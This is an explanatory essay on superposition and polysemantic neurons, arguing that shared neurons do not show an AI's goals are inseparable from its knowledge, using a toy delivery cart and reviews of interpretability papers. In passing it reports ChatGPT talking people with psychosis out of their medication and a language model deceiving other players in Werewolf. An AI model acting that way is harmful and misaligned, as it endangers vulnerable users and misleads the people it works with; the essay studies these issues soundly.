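# Mixed neurons and separable functions: goals and knowledge in neural networks

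## The argument from mixed neurons, and what "entangled" can mean

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a camera image, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, adjusts the strengths of the connections between neurons (the *weights*) until the outputs score well. Researchers have found that neurons in trained networks often do more than one job. In a network that pursues a goal, the same neuron may respond both to the goal and to some fact about the network's surroundings.

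Some writers infer from this mixing that such a network has no goals separable from its knowledge. If they are right, this undermines the familiar worry that an advanced AI could understand human values very well and still not act on them.

### Neurons, features and directions

For any one input, each neuron in a layer outputs one number. The list of these numbers is the layer's *activation vector*, a point in an activation space with one dimension per neuron. Two neurons give a plane, and the same geometry applies with four thousand. A *feature* is a property of the input, or of the network's own state, that the network represents and can use, such as the text being in French. A feature's *direction* is a unit vector (an arrow of length one) in activation space. The stronger the feature, the further it moves the activation vector in that direction.

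Much of the current use of these terms comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). The paper calls a representation linear if the activation vector is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by that feature's strength. It also acknowledges that a satisfactory definition of "feature" is hard to find, and works with three candidates. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, adds the condition that a structure in activation space counts as a feature only if it causally affects the presence or expression of the concept in question.

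A toy case shows how neurons get mixed. Take the controller of a delivery cart, with a layer of only two neurons and two features to store. One feature is a goal, *go to the kitchen*. The other is a fact, *the lift is out of order*. A tidy designer would give each its own neuron, but training need not arrive at that arrangement. Suppose the goal has the direction (0.71, 0.71) and the fact the direction (0.71, −0.71), which is the tidy arrangement turned by 45 degrees. The two neurons then put out these numbers:

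| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Goal only | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Fact only | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Both | 1.41 | 0 |

Neuron 1 outputs the same value for the goal alone as for the fact alone. Neuron 2 outputs zero both when neither feature is present and when both are. Someone watching only one neuron could not tell the cart's goal apart from what it had registered about the lift. Both neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features.

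Brains have something similar. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) opens with the example of a human neuron that became famous for responding to pictures of Jennifer Aniston but also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. Elhage and colleagues write that neurons that match one clean feature seem to be rare in large language models.

Polysemantic neurons are easily confused with *superposition*, which is the encoding of more features than a layer has dimensions, as directions that are nearly but not exactly orthogonal (at right angles). *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) gives the same definition in terms of counting: a layer of dimension *n* may linearly represent many more than *n* features. The cart's layer has no superposition, since it holds two features in two dimensions at a right angle. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural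 Networks*, use the same 45-degree turn to make the point that a neuron's mixed responses depend on the choice of axes, whereas the angle between two features does not. If the layer must also represent a third feature, *the battery is low*, the new direction must overlap with at least one of the others, because a plane cannot hold three directions that are all at right angles. A reading of one feature will then pick up a little of another, an error called *interference*.

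Elhage and colleagues deliberately produced superposition by training a small network to pass five features through a two-dimensional layer and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When they were mostly absent, it stored more than two, with some interference. So superposition occurs in trained networks, at least in toy ones. It remains one possible explanation of polysemantic neurons in large models, but Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their results carry over.

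### Knowing, caring and the goal slot

The *knowing–caring distinction* is the claim that a system can represent what people value without any motivation to promote it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw it in *Wouldn’t AI recognize our intrinsic moral worth?*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their example is ChatGPT, which seems to understand that people with psychosis should take their medication and sleep regularly, but has talked such people out of their medication. They compare this to lecturing a sociopath on ethics, who may well understand the lecture but not behave any differently. Another page of the supplement, *Orthogonality*, gives the example of an alien that could learn to calculate correctly which remarks humans find funny without finding any of them delightful.

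People who don't expect the worst also draw this distinction. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* grants that one can know what "helpfulness" and "honesty" mean without being motivated by either. But the essay says it may be important that language models learn such human concepts very early, from the mass of human writing in their first phase of training.

The distinction often comes with a mechanical picture, which Joe Carlsmith describes well in *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*. In this picture, an AI's cognition consists of a "goal slot", which holds whatever the system pursues, and a "goal-pursuing engine", which includes a model of the world, a capacity to work out means to ends, and other abilities. On this view, when training changes the system's goal, it replaces the content of the slot, and the unchanged engine then pursues the new goal. If *laundry* replaces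 *kitchen* in the slot, the cart keeps its map of the building and its information about the lift.

Carlsmith presents this picture as an assumption that people in AI alignment tend to make, not as a claim about real networks. He calls it "a very open question" how closely the mechanics of a trained network will match it, and the alternative he has in mind is a "messy" tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires. The goal slot is therefore an idealisation even for people who reason with it, which makes it tempting to criticise.

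### The argument in four steps

Laid out in order, the argument from mixed neurons runs as follows.

1. Goal-related features and factual features share neurons.
2. So no part of the network is the goal, and no part is the knowledge.
3. So the goal cannot vary while the knowledge stays fixed.
4. So the knowing–caring distinction does not apply to such a network.

The last step relies on a comparison between two systems. Saying that a system knows what people value but does not care suggests that another system could have the same knowledge and care. If goals cannot vary while knowledge stays fixed, no such pair exists, and "knowing without caring" does not describe anything.

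The first step, that goals and facts share neurons, is a claim about *storage*. We establish it by recording which neurons respond to what, as in the table for the cart. The third step, that the goal cannot vary on its own, is a claim about *intervention*, meaning what would happen if someone, or some training process, altered the goal. In the field's vocabulary, to *read* a feature is to recover its strength from the activation vector, and to *write* it is to change that strength by altering the vector. If the third step is right, nobody can write the goal and leave the knowledge as it was. The system would then lack *functional separability*, which is the possibility of changing what a system pursues while what it knows stays fixed, and the reverse, with the expected effects on behaviour.

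Even a strict definition of "polysemantic" does not establish the third step without a further premise. Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic only if altering its activations affects the behaviour that goes with both concepts, so on their definition the first step already contains an intervention. But that intervention alters one neuron at a time, while the third step covers every possible alteration, including coordinated changes to many neurons at once.

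### Where the inference appears in print

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) make this argument in one sentence of *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, where they infer a lack of control from shared storage. Their practical concern is that when several AI agents built on language models talk to each other, use tools and keep memories, a false claim can spread and become entrenched, and nobody can say afterwards what evidence the agents had for it. They propose keeping a separate, explicit record of each agent's beliefs, with entries for strength, uncertainty, evidence, source reliability and susceptibility to manipulation, and a filter that rejects badly supported updates. They say they use "belief" as an engineering term and do not credit language models with human-like beliefs.

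A proposal of that kind needs a reason why the model's own internals will not serve as the record, and they find it in what they call the entanglement of representations. Most of the passage is measured. They write that overlapping features *complicate* oversight of beliefs and that superposition *hinders* attempts to trace behaviour to a few mechanisms. They even cite evidence that signals about the truth can exist inside a model while its output is false. But they also make a stronger claim, that because features share parameters and dimensions, semantic content, epistemic status and strategic intent cannot be separated into "independently controllable variables".

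Here intent corresponds to the goal, and content and epistemic status to the knowledge, so the sentence goes from the first step of the argument to the third, but not to the fourth. The support for it is weaker than the wording suggests. The works Li and colleagues cite for it include *Toy Models of Superposition* and two papers that present sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which are methods for separating overlapping features so that people can inspect them. The trials that Li and colleagues report measure how well their external filter works. For example, it cut unsafe responses from 67.92% to 8.19% on a test of deception with images. The trials do not test whether anyone could change a model's intent separately from the rest.

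They make a similar point earlier with the party game Werewolf, in which hidden "wolves" try to survive the villagers' votes. A wolf accuses its partner, the villagers vote the partner out, and the accuser looks trustworthy. They write that when a language model plays this move, its internal state shifts towards "honesty" and "helpfulness", and that it has no disentangled representation to separate the honest act from the hidden intent. They report no measurement of the shift.

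*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) comes close to the second step, that no part of the network is the goal, by a different argument. Its researchers trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two artificial tasks that involved sorting points into two groups. They then trained another classifier to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned, but it failed. The paper attributes this to multiple realisability: so many different settings of the weights accomplish a task that they share no signature, and goals are "not directly encoded". This explanation doesn't involve superposition. Sorting points into two groups is a rather minimal goal. The experiment also compared many networks, so it leaves open what one could find inside a single network by watching it run.

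The argument has a philosophical precursor. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that if a certain family of neural-network models of memory is right, then beliefs and desires as common sense conceives them do not exist. They took no position on whether the models are right. They held that common sense is committed to *propositional modularity*, the view that beliefs and desires are functionally discrete states that have meanings and cause behaviour. For example, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Alice can want to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, both of which she can do at the office, and it makes sense to say that she went there only because of the second desire.

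Both examples are about what can change or act by itself. Neither requires the belief about the keys to have its own spot in Henry's brain. Ramsey and colleagues were mainly concerned with separating one belief from another, though they thought the argument extended to desires. The argument from mixed neurons requires a division between goals as a group and knowledge as a group.

### Five things "entangled" can mean

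Li and colleagues write that features share "parameters and dimensions", which are two different things. Dimensions belong to the activation vector, which is different for every input. Parameters are the weights, which change only during training. The word "entangled" is used for at least five arrangements, including these two.

- *Shared neurons.* The same neurons respond to a goal feature and to a factual feature, as both of the cart's neurons do.
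- *Interfering directions.* The directions of the two features overlap, so that the strength of one distorts the reading of the other. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) describes such interference between pieces of knowledge in TaxiGPT, a model that moves through a world of street intersections: it can have a correct representation of the streets and apply it to the wrong place.
- *Conjunctive codes.* The network represents combinations, such as *kitchen goal with broken lift*, so that the change needed to alter the goal depends on the fact. The contrast is an *additive code*, in which each feature adds its own direction whatever the others are; *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) calls that simpler model a "bag of features" and reviews proposals for structure beyond it.
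- *Policies that merge goals with facts.* The network has learned a mapping from situations straight to actions, or to how good each action is, and does not plan from a model of the world at the moment of choice. The cart turns left at the broken lift because turning left there paid off in training, and no separate step consults a destination.
- *Coupled learning.* A training update meant to alter what the system pursues also alters what it knows, or the other way round.

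Any of these can occur without some of the others. The cart, for example, has shared neurons but no interfering directions. Coupled learning depends on how the network was trained, so it could affect even a network that gave every feature its own neuron. The goal and the knowledge would be in different neurons, but each training update would still have changed both.

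## How features that share neurons are read and written separately

The delivery cart's two-neuron layer can also represent the same goal and fact along less symmetrical directions. Suppose the goal *go to the kitchen* has the direction g = (0.6, 0.8), and the fact *the lift is out of order* has the direction k = (0.8, −0.6). Both vectors have length one, and they are at a right angle because their *dot product* (the sum of the products of their matching entries) is zero: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (−0.6) = 0.

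Suppose the goal has strength 2 and the fact strength 3, where a negative strength for the goal would mean that the cart is to keep away from the kitchen. In an additive code, the activation vector is then

x = 2g + 3k = (3.6, −0.2)

The goal and the fact can each be read from x with a dot product, although neither number in x represents either one alone. The dot product of x with g is 0.6 × 3.6 + 0.8 × (−0.2) = 2, and its dot product with k is 0.8 × 3.6 + (−0.6) × (−0.2) = 3. Both readings are exact because g and k are at right angles, so neither feature affects the reading of the other.

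To write the goal, one adds a multiple of g. Adding −4g, which is (−2.4, −3.2), changes the output of both neurons, yet only the goal reading moves:

| State of the layer | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Goal reading | Fact reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3.6 | −0.2 | 2 | 3 |
| After adding −4g | 1.2 | −3.4 | −2 | 3 |
| After setting neuron 1 to zero instead | 0 | −0.2 | −0.16 | 0.12 |

The bottom row shows the result of switching off one neuron. The goal and the fact both nearly vanish, because this moves the activation vector in a direction that is partly g and partly k. A researcher who ran only this test could easily conclude, wrongly, that the two cannot be changed separately. Changing the goal alone requires changing both neurons at once, in the ratio 0.6 to 0.8. Changing the fact alone also requires changing both neurons. Adding −3k erases the fact and leaves the goal at 2.

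As before, both neurons are polysemantic, but there is no superposition or interference. At least within this layer, the goal can vary while the fact stays fixed. The cart's behavior then depends on how later layers use the two readings.

### Overlapping directions

Exact reading does not require the right angle, though it makes the arithmetic easy. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes two vectors for each feature. When a feature is active, it adds its *representation vector* to the activation vector. To read the feature, one takes the dot product of the activation vector with the feature's *probe vector*. The two vectors were the same in the cart, but they can differ.

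Suppose the goal has the representation vector (1, 0) and the fact has (0.6, 0.8). These overlap considerably, with a dot product of 0.6. If the goal has strength 2 and the fact has strength 3, the activation vector is (3.8, 2.4). Reading the goal with its own representation vector gives 3.8 instead of 2, because the fact adds 1.8. The probe vector (1, −0.75) gives the correct value, 3.8 − 1.8 = 2, because it is at a right angle to the fact's representation vector. Similarly, the probe (0, 1.25) is at a right angle to the goal's representation vector and gives 3 for the fact. Adding −4 times the goal's representation vector to the activation vector changes the goal reading to −2 and leaves the fact reading at 3.

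Whether two features can be read separately therefore depends on the angle between one feature's representation vector and the other feature's probe. Garg and colleagues construct layers in which the representation vectors cluster tightly around one direction and the probes around another, yet every feature can still be read accurately. They also show that such arrangements need long vectors. If all vectors have a length close to one, each feature's probe must nearly coincide with its representation vector, and different features must be nearly at right angles.

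Linear probes can read two features exactly from two neurons whenever the features' representation vectors point along different lines. With three features in two neurons, no set of linear probes can read all three exactly in every combination.

Mixed neurons can also arise in a layer that has not run out of room. Shi and colleagues describe 2024 work by Lecomte and colleagues on *incidental polysemanticity*, which occurs in networks wide enough to give every feature an orthogonal direction. Random starting weights can place several features near the same neuron, and either noise or a training penalty that favours sparse activity can then keep them there. A network might also encode a property non-linearly, so that the property has no single direction, or memorise its inputs in a dense code that has no real features. The list of unrelated inputs that activate a neuron looks much the same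 in all these cases.

### Three features in two neurons

Most of the theory of superposition starts from the small network with which Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in 2022. Write f for the list of feature strengths and W for the table of weights whose columns are the features' directions. The layer's activation vector is Wf. The network then tries to recover the strengths:

f̂ = ReLU(WᵀWf + b)

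Multiplying by Wᵀ takes the dot product of the activation vector with each feature's direction. The offset b is learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training minimises the squared difference between f̂ and f, weighted by each feature's importance.

The cart's third feature is *the battery is low*. For three equally important and equally rare features in two neurons, the best arrangement in this model is a triangle, with the directions 120 degrees apart and a dot product of −½ between each pair. Each feature gets two thirds of a dimension, in a sense that Elhage and colleagues define precisely.

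If only the kitchen goal is active, at strength 2, the three dot products are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, leaving the correct strengths of 2, 0 and 0. As Shi and colleagues point out, this works at any strength, so a plane can hold three features without error as long as only one is active at a time.

When features are active at the same time, they are read with errors. If the goal and the lift fact both have strength 2, each is read as 2 − 1 = 1, half its true value. If all three features are active at the same strength, their arrows cancel and the activation vector is (0, 0). An input with no features gives the same vector, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart.

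Writing has the same defect. If only the lift fact is active, at strength 3, adding the goal at strength 2 lowers the reading of the fact from 3 to 2, and the goal reads 0.5. In this layer, one cannot write the goal without disturbing what the cart has registered about the lift, at least as this decoder reads it.

This adds little to the training loss when each feature is rarely active, because two features are then rarely active at once. If each of the three features is active on half of all inputs, independently of the others, two or more coincide on half of all inputs. If each is active on 5% of inputs, this happens on only 0.7% of them. The network also gets to keep a third feature that it would otherwise have to drop. A version of the network without ReLU never gains from storing more features than it has dimensions. A slightly negative offset b also helps by discarding small false readings,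 though it shrinks the true ones a little.

### Four thousand neurons

A plane is an extreme case. In a space with thousands of dimensions there is much more room. The general formula for reading feature *i* with its own direction is

reading of *i* = *f*ᵢ + Σ *f*ⱼ (*w*ᵢ · *w*ⱼ), summed over all other features *j*

which is the true strength plus every other feature's strength times its overlap with *i*. The corresponding formula for writing is even simpler. Adding δ times the direction of *i* shifts the reading of *j* by

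δ (*w*ᵢ · *w*ⱼ)

How separately features can be read and written depends on how much their directions overlap. Two random directions in a space with *n* dimensions have a dot product that averages zero and is typically about 1/√*n* in size. In a layer with 4,096 neurons, that is 1/64, or about 0.016. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) derives the same square-root rule for directions that a network has packed well. In its trained toy models, the most important features were nearly orthogonal, and the less important ones overlapped more.

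If 100 other features are active at strength 1 when someone reads the cart's goal, each adds an error of about 1/64. Some errors are positive and some negative, so they partly cancel. Their sum is typically √100 × 1/64, or about 0.16, compared with a strength of perhaps 1 for the goal feature itself. A write of strength 5, a strong push by these standards, typically shifts the reading of any other feature by 5/64, or about 0.08.

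Those are typical values. If the layer holds a million features in random directions, the one that overlaps most with the goal will overlap about five times as much as the typical feature, so the same write would shift its reading by roughly 0.4. Rewriting the goal might therefore noticeably disturb a handful of facts out of a million, and nothing suggests that those facts would be related to the goal.

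### Features that belong together

The estimate of 1/64 assumes that feature directions are random, which they aren't in trained networks. Elhage and colleagues studied features that tend to occur together, as fur, ears and eyes do in pictures of animals. Their toy networks tended to store such features at right angles. When there wasn't enough room, the networks placed the features closer together than random directions would be, and when there was even less room, they merged them. If two features a and b are always active together, a network short of room may store only their combination, (a + b)/√2, and drop the difference between them.

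This could happen to a goal and a fact. Suppose that in training the cart was sent to the charging dock always and only when its battery was low. A network short of space could store the goal and the fact as a single merged feature. A test case with the dock goal at strength 1 and a full battery would then read as ½ for the goal and ½ for the low battery. No write in this layer could change one without changing the other, because the layer doesn't represent the difference between them.

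That is real inseparability, and it is probably the strongest support for the argument from mixed neurons to be found in the geometry of superposition. But it arises only when the goal and the fact are correlated in the training data and the network is short of room for them. Sharing neurons is not enough to produce it. In larger toy networks, Elhage and colleagues found that the features within each correlated group were nearly orthogonal to one another, even though the layer as a whole was in superposition.

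Later work uses more realistic correlations. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) uses text instead of synthetic data and records which of the most frequent words occur in each line or paragraph. This gives about 1.6 million training examples in which the true features are known and have the correlations of real language. According to a summary by Shi and colleagues, correlated features can help to reconstruct one another, and networks with limited space or a penalty on large weights arrange them in clusters and cycles that resemble structures reported in language models.

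So the overlap between related features may be much higher than 1/64. Two directions 60 degrees apart have an overlap of 0.5, and a write of strength 5 along one would shift a plain reading of the other by 2.5 instead of 0.08. Finding out whether a particular goal can be rewritten without side effects on a particular fact therefore requires measuring the angle between their directions.

### A goal that is always on

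The case for tolerating overlap also depends on each feature being inactive most of the time. A feature for a fact about the lift mostly meets this condition, since most of a cart's day has nothing to do with lifts. A goal feature may not, because if the cart pursues one destination for hours, the feature is active on every input during that time and adds a little interference to every reading.

As long as the goal's strength is constant, its interference with other readings is constant too, and a learned offset can subtract it. If the strength has always been 5 and a write changes it to −5, every other reading typically shifts by 10/64, about 0.16, and the old offsets no longer cancel the interference.

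However, a feature that is active more often tends to get more room. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store five equally rare features in two dimensions, which produced a regular pentagon. When they made one feature more frequent, the other four moved away from it. When all the features were active most of the time, the most important ones did not share dimensions. If this carries over to large networks, an important goal that is active for long stretches should overlap less with other features than most features in its layer do. This is a prediction from toy models, in which no goals were measured.

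### How many features a layer can make available

The third limit is on the number of features that can be active at once. Garg and colleagues prove results about this limit that separate two meanings of storing features linearly. It can mean that the activation vector is a sum of the features' representation vectors (*linear representation*), or that a fixed linear probe can read off each feature (*linear accessibility*). The first does not imply the second, at least not at the same width, although Elhage and colleagues had treated the second as a consequence of the first.

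Suppose a layer must be able to represent *m* possible features, of which at most *k* are active on any input, with strengths between −1 and 1. If the reader may use any method, classical results on *compressed sensing* (the recovery of sparse signals from few measurements) show that a number of neurons proportional to *k* log(*m*/*k*) is enough. The method used in these results searches for the sparsest set of feature strengths that would produce the observed activation vector. If the reader must use fixed linear probes, the number of neurons has to grow almost as fast as the square of *k*. Garg and colleagues show that about *k*² log *m* neurons are enough and that no arrangement can do much better.

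The square comes from the need to limit the total error when *k* features are active. If their errors all point the same way, the total is up to *k* times the largest overlap, so keeping it below a tolerance ε requires every overlap to be below ε/*k*. Random directions have overlaps that small once the number of neurons is about log *m*/(ε/*k*)², or *k*² log *m*/ε². The harder part of the paper shows that choosing the probe vectors cleverly does not avoid this. Adding an offset and an activation function to each probe does not help significantly either.

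Since *m* appears only inside a logarithm, the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its number of neurons. The tighter limit is on how many features can be active at once. With 4,096 neurons, a million features and a tolerance of 0.5, the proof for random directions guarantees accurate readings for only about four active features at a time.

This guarantee is consistent with the earlier estimate, in which 100 active features caused an error of just 0.16. The guarantee covers every feature and every combination, including those in which all errors add up, while the estimate is for one feature on a typical input. With a typical error of 0.16, an inactive feature will be misread as having a strength above 0.5 about once in 1,450 inputs. That rate is low for one feature, but across a million inactive features it would produce nearly 700 false readings per input.

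The argument from mixed neurons concerns both a goal and the knowledge that goes with it, so neither figure is enough to settle the matter alone. The typical error is enough to check whether a new goal has left one particular fact intact. Showing that *nothing* the network knows has changed would require something closer to the guarantee, which linear probes can't provide in a layer of this size.

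### Features taken from a production model

The features of a toy network are known in advance, but in 2022 nobody had a list of the features in a large language model. Since then, researchers have usually estimated one with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small extra network that expands an activation vector into a much longer list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and rebuilds the vector as a sum of learned directions. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises feature activity, so the autoencoder uses few features at a time.

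*Scaling Monosemanticity*, which Anthropic published in May 2024, applied this to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in commercial use. The largest of three autoencoders had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active on any token (a word or a piece of one), so the figure of 100 in the estimate above looks a little low but plausible. With 300 features of strength 1 in 4,096 dimensions, the typical reading error would be 0.27. Anthropic has not published the layer's actual width.

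The researchers also found that for 82% of the features they sampled from the smallest autoencoder, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. The features were also easier to interpret than the neurons. When another model explained a feature or a neuron and then used the explanation to predict its activity on new text, the predictions were significantly more accurate for features on average. So in a production model, as in the cart, a list of what each neuron responds to is a poor guide to what the network represents.

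The researchers then wrote features by holding them at chosen strengths while the model ran. One feature responded to many sorts of error in computer code, from misspelt variables to division by zero. When they forced this feature to a high value and showed the model correct code, the model produced an error message. When they forced it to a strongly negative value on code with a bug, the model predicted the output that the code would have produced without the bug. They report that writing features could also change the model's demeanour, preferences and *stated* goals.

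These results are good evidence that writing along a direction spread over many neurons can have a specific and intelligible effect, but weaker evidence that nothing else changed. The writes were often very large, and interference grows in proportion to the write. To make the model describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge, the researchers set the bridge feature to ten times the highest value they had seen. The autoencoders also reproduced the layer imperfectly, explaining at least 65% of the variation in its activity. In the largest autoencoder, about 65% of the features never became active in a sample of ten million tokens.

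Doubts about the method have since grown. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that autoencoders whose directions stay close to their random starting values score nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. They also note that some concepts in language models vary along curves or take up several dimensions, so a single direction captures only part of them.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) addresses when such a list of features is more than a convenient description. It assumes that each activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a fixed and suitably well-behaved set. It illustrates its main theorem with a dictionary of words for describing situations. Any other dictionary that has one word fewer but can still describe every situation perfectly must use twice as many words for some of them. If the theorem applies to a real network, the claim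 that its goal and knowledge are separate features has a definite meaning, because merging them would make some descriptions much longer. Whether any large model meets the theorem's conditions is an empirical question.

### The same features in different mixtures

None of this depends on which neurons a feature uses. This follows from an observation by Elhage and colleagues that rotating all the feature directions in their basic toy model together doesn't change what the model does. If O is a rotation, then (OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀW, and the output depends on W only through WᵀW.

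We can apply this to the cart by rotating its layer so that the activation vector (3.6, −0.2) becomes (2, 3), and rotating the next layer's incoming weights to match. Neuron 1 now encodes the goal and neuron 2 encodes the fact. The cart behaves exactly as before on every input, and it responds exactly as before to every write, provided that the write is rotated too. The original and rotated networks therefore have the same functional separability, although the neurons are completely mixed in the original and not mixed at all in the rotated one. Anyone who inferred inseparability from mixing would have to judge the two networks differently.

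The proof applies only to layers that pass their numbers on without applying a function to each neuron separately. Many layers do apply such a function, often ReLU, and then a rotation changes the result. In these layers, Elhage and colleagues found that some neurons each represented a single feature, and that mixing increased as features became rarer. The choice of neurons is therefore not arbitrary in these layers, but it still depends more on how often features occur than on what they are for.

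Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, trained pairs of toy networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Each network had to store 64 features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. The researchers picked out the features that both networks in a pair had learned, and found hardly any neurons that mixed them in the same way. For almost every neuron, the best match in the other network had a correlation below 0.5. When they used sparse autoencoders to separate the features and compared those instead, the networks with 16 and 32 neurons looked much more alike. The pair with 8 neurons looked less alike, perhaps because they had few features in common.

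Longon and colleagues then repeated the comparison with two kinds of full-size image classifier, ResNet50 and a vision transformer. Separating the features made independently trained copies look more alike in the deep layers of both, but less alike in an intermediate layer of ResNet50. This evidence is indirect, since nobody knows the true features of these networks. They acknowledge that the autoencoders might have constructed new representations instead of uncovering shared ones.

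Even the angles between features can depend on the weights a network starts with. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports a test in which ten small networks learned the same task from different starting weights. The researchers measured how much each feature overlapped with the others in each network, then compared these overlaps for every pair of networks. The correlation between two networks' overlaps was only about 0.17 when the features were uncorrelated in the data, but between 0.80 and 0.92, depending on network size, when all the features were correlated with one another.

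If a goal and a fact are unrelated in the training data but overlap in the network, another training run would probably have made the goal overlap with something else, so the overlap is no evidence that the network needs the fact in order to have the goal. If the same overlap appears across training runs, the goal and the fact probably occurred together in the data, and the next step is to check whether the network still represents the difference between them.

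## When a goal can be read but not changed on its own

So far, the delivery cart has used additive codes. If a(goal) is what the goal contributes to the activation vector and b(fact) is what the fact contributes, then

x(goal, fact) = a(goal) + b(fact)

In some networks, the step from one goal to another is the same vector for every fact. With two goals and two facts, the four possible activation vectors are then the corners of a parallelogram. Other networks can represent goals and facts without this regularity. The goal may then be easy to read, but no single vector will change it for every fact.

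### One neuron for each combination

Suppose the cart has two possible goals, the charging dock (0) and the kitchen (1), and the lift is either working (0) or out of order (1). Its layer now has four neurons, one for each pair of goal and fact, and exactly one of them is active at a time:

| State | Neuron 00 | Neuron 01 | Neuron 10 | Neuron 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dock, lift working | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
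| Dock, lift broken | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Kitchen, lift working | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Kitchen, lift broken | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This is a conjunctive code. One linear probe reads the goal from it without error by adding the outputs of neurons 10 and 11, and another reads the fact by adding the outputs of neurons 01 and 11.

Changing the goal is harder than reading it. Redirecting the cart from the dock to the kitchen requires adding (−1, 0, 1, 0) if the lift is working and (0, −1, 0, 1) if it is broken. These vectors are at a right angle, so neither is even a rough substitute for the other.

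The obvious compromise is their average, (−½, −½, ½, ½). Adding it to the state "dock, lift working" gives

(1, 0, 0, 0) + (−½, −½, ½, ½) = (½, −½, ½, ½)

Neurons 10 and 11 now have the same output. Suppose a later unit driven by neuron 10 sends the cart to the lift, and another driven by neuron 11 sends it up a ramp. Both units respond equally, and the same happens if the lift was already broken. The units that steer the cart to the kitchen therefore no longer receive any information about the lift.

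Checking this write with the two linear probes would not reveal the damage. The goal probe gives ½ + ½ = 1 and the fact probe gives −½ + ½ = 0, which are both correct. But the fact remains only as a difference between the two *dock* neurons, which the kitchen units don't use.

The trouble is that, besides the goal and the fact, this code contains a third quantity: whether the two numbers match (00 and 11) or differ (01 and 10). Changing the goal alone must turn a match into a mismatch or a mismatch into a match, depending on the fact. The average vector leaves this third quantity unchanged.

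In the earlier two-neuron layer, the goal and the fact could vary separately even though both neurons were mixed. Here every neuron has one clear meaning, but no single vector changes the goal alone. Someone who relied on neuron labels to judge whether the goal could be changed on its own would be wrong about both layers.

The goal in the four-neuron code can still be changed on its own. Swapping the output of neuron 00 with that of neuron 10, and 01 with 11, changes the goal in every state and preserves the fact. But this requires knowing which neurons to pair, and with ten yes-or-no facts instead of one, there would be 1,024 pairs. So a conjunctive code can make it laborious to change the goal alone, but the third step of the argument from mixed neurons requires this to be impossible.

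### Neuron overlap in an image model

One study, *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni, 2025), does report a link between mixed neurons and poor separability in CLIP, a model that matches images to captions. The researchers made 500 pictures of simple coloured shapes and recorded which of 16 properties (five shapes, six colours and five positions) coincided with high activity in each neuron. For every pair of properties, they compared a measure of neuron overlap with how far apart the two properties lay in CLIP's final output.

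In pairs with a higher overlap score, the two members tended to lie closer together, and a simple classifier confused them more often. In the results section, Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues call this a weak correlation that needs further investigation, though their conclusion describes superposition as "a key bottleneck". They tested one model and didn't intervene on any neuron.

Another problem is that the overlap score, as printed, can't distinguish shared neurons from separate ones. It adds up the two properties' shares of each neuron's preferences across the 1,000 most selective neurons. If one neuron prefers only red and another only squares, they add 1 + 1 = 2 to the score for red and square. Two neurons that each divide their preference equally between red and square also add 2. The correlation is therefore weak evidence of whether the two properties share neurons.

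In a more informative example from the same paper, the researchers gave CLIP a picture of a red square and a green circle with the caption "a green square". A heatmap of the regions that contributed most to the match highlighted both objects. This is a failure of *binding*, which means assigning properties to the right objects. We would expect a purely additive code to fail this way, because red + square + green + circle is the same sum as green + square + red + circle. A code with a separate feature for "green square" would avoid this problem. CLIP's mistake might come from too little conjunctive coding rather than too much mixing, though the researchers didn't test this.

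### What a conjunctive code is good for

Conjunctive codes also make some decisions easier. Suppose the cart must turn left in two cases, "kitchen, lift working" and "dock, lift broken", and right in the other two. In the four-neuron code, a later unit can pick out the left turns by adding neurons 10 and 01. No weighted sum can do this in an additive code, because for any weights, the sums for 00 and 11 add up to the same total as the sums for 01 and 10. So 01 and 10 can't both be above a threshold while 00 and 11 are both below it.

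Neuroscientists call a related arrangement *mixed selectivity*, in which neurons respond to combinations of task variables. Shi and colleagues review two studies that point to a trade-off. Rigotti and colleagues found in 2013 that nonlinear mixing makes the activity of a group of neurons occupy more dimensions, which helps a linear reader classify combinations. Orhan and Ma calculated in 2015 that mixing can make it harder to recover the individual stimuli. In their numerical comparisons, mixing impaired this recovery more than halving the strength of the neurons' responses did.

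So a network has a reason to use either kind of code. If the parts of a situation vary independently, an additive code is more compact. The saving is small with two binary variables, where the additive code varies in two dimensions and the conjunctive code in three, but it grows very fast with the number of variables.

### Five independent processes

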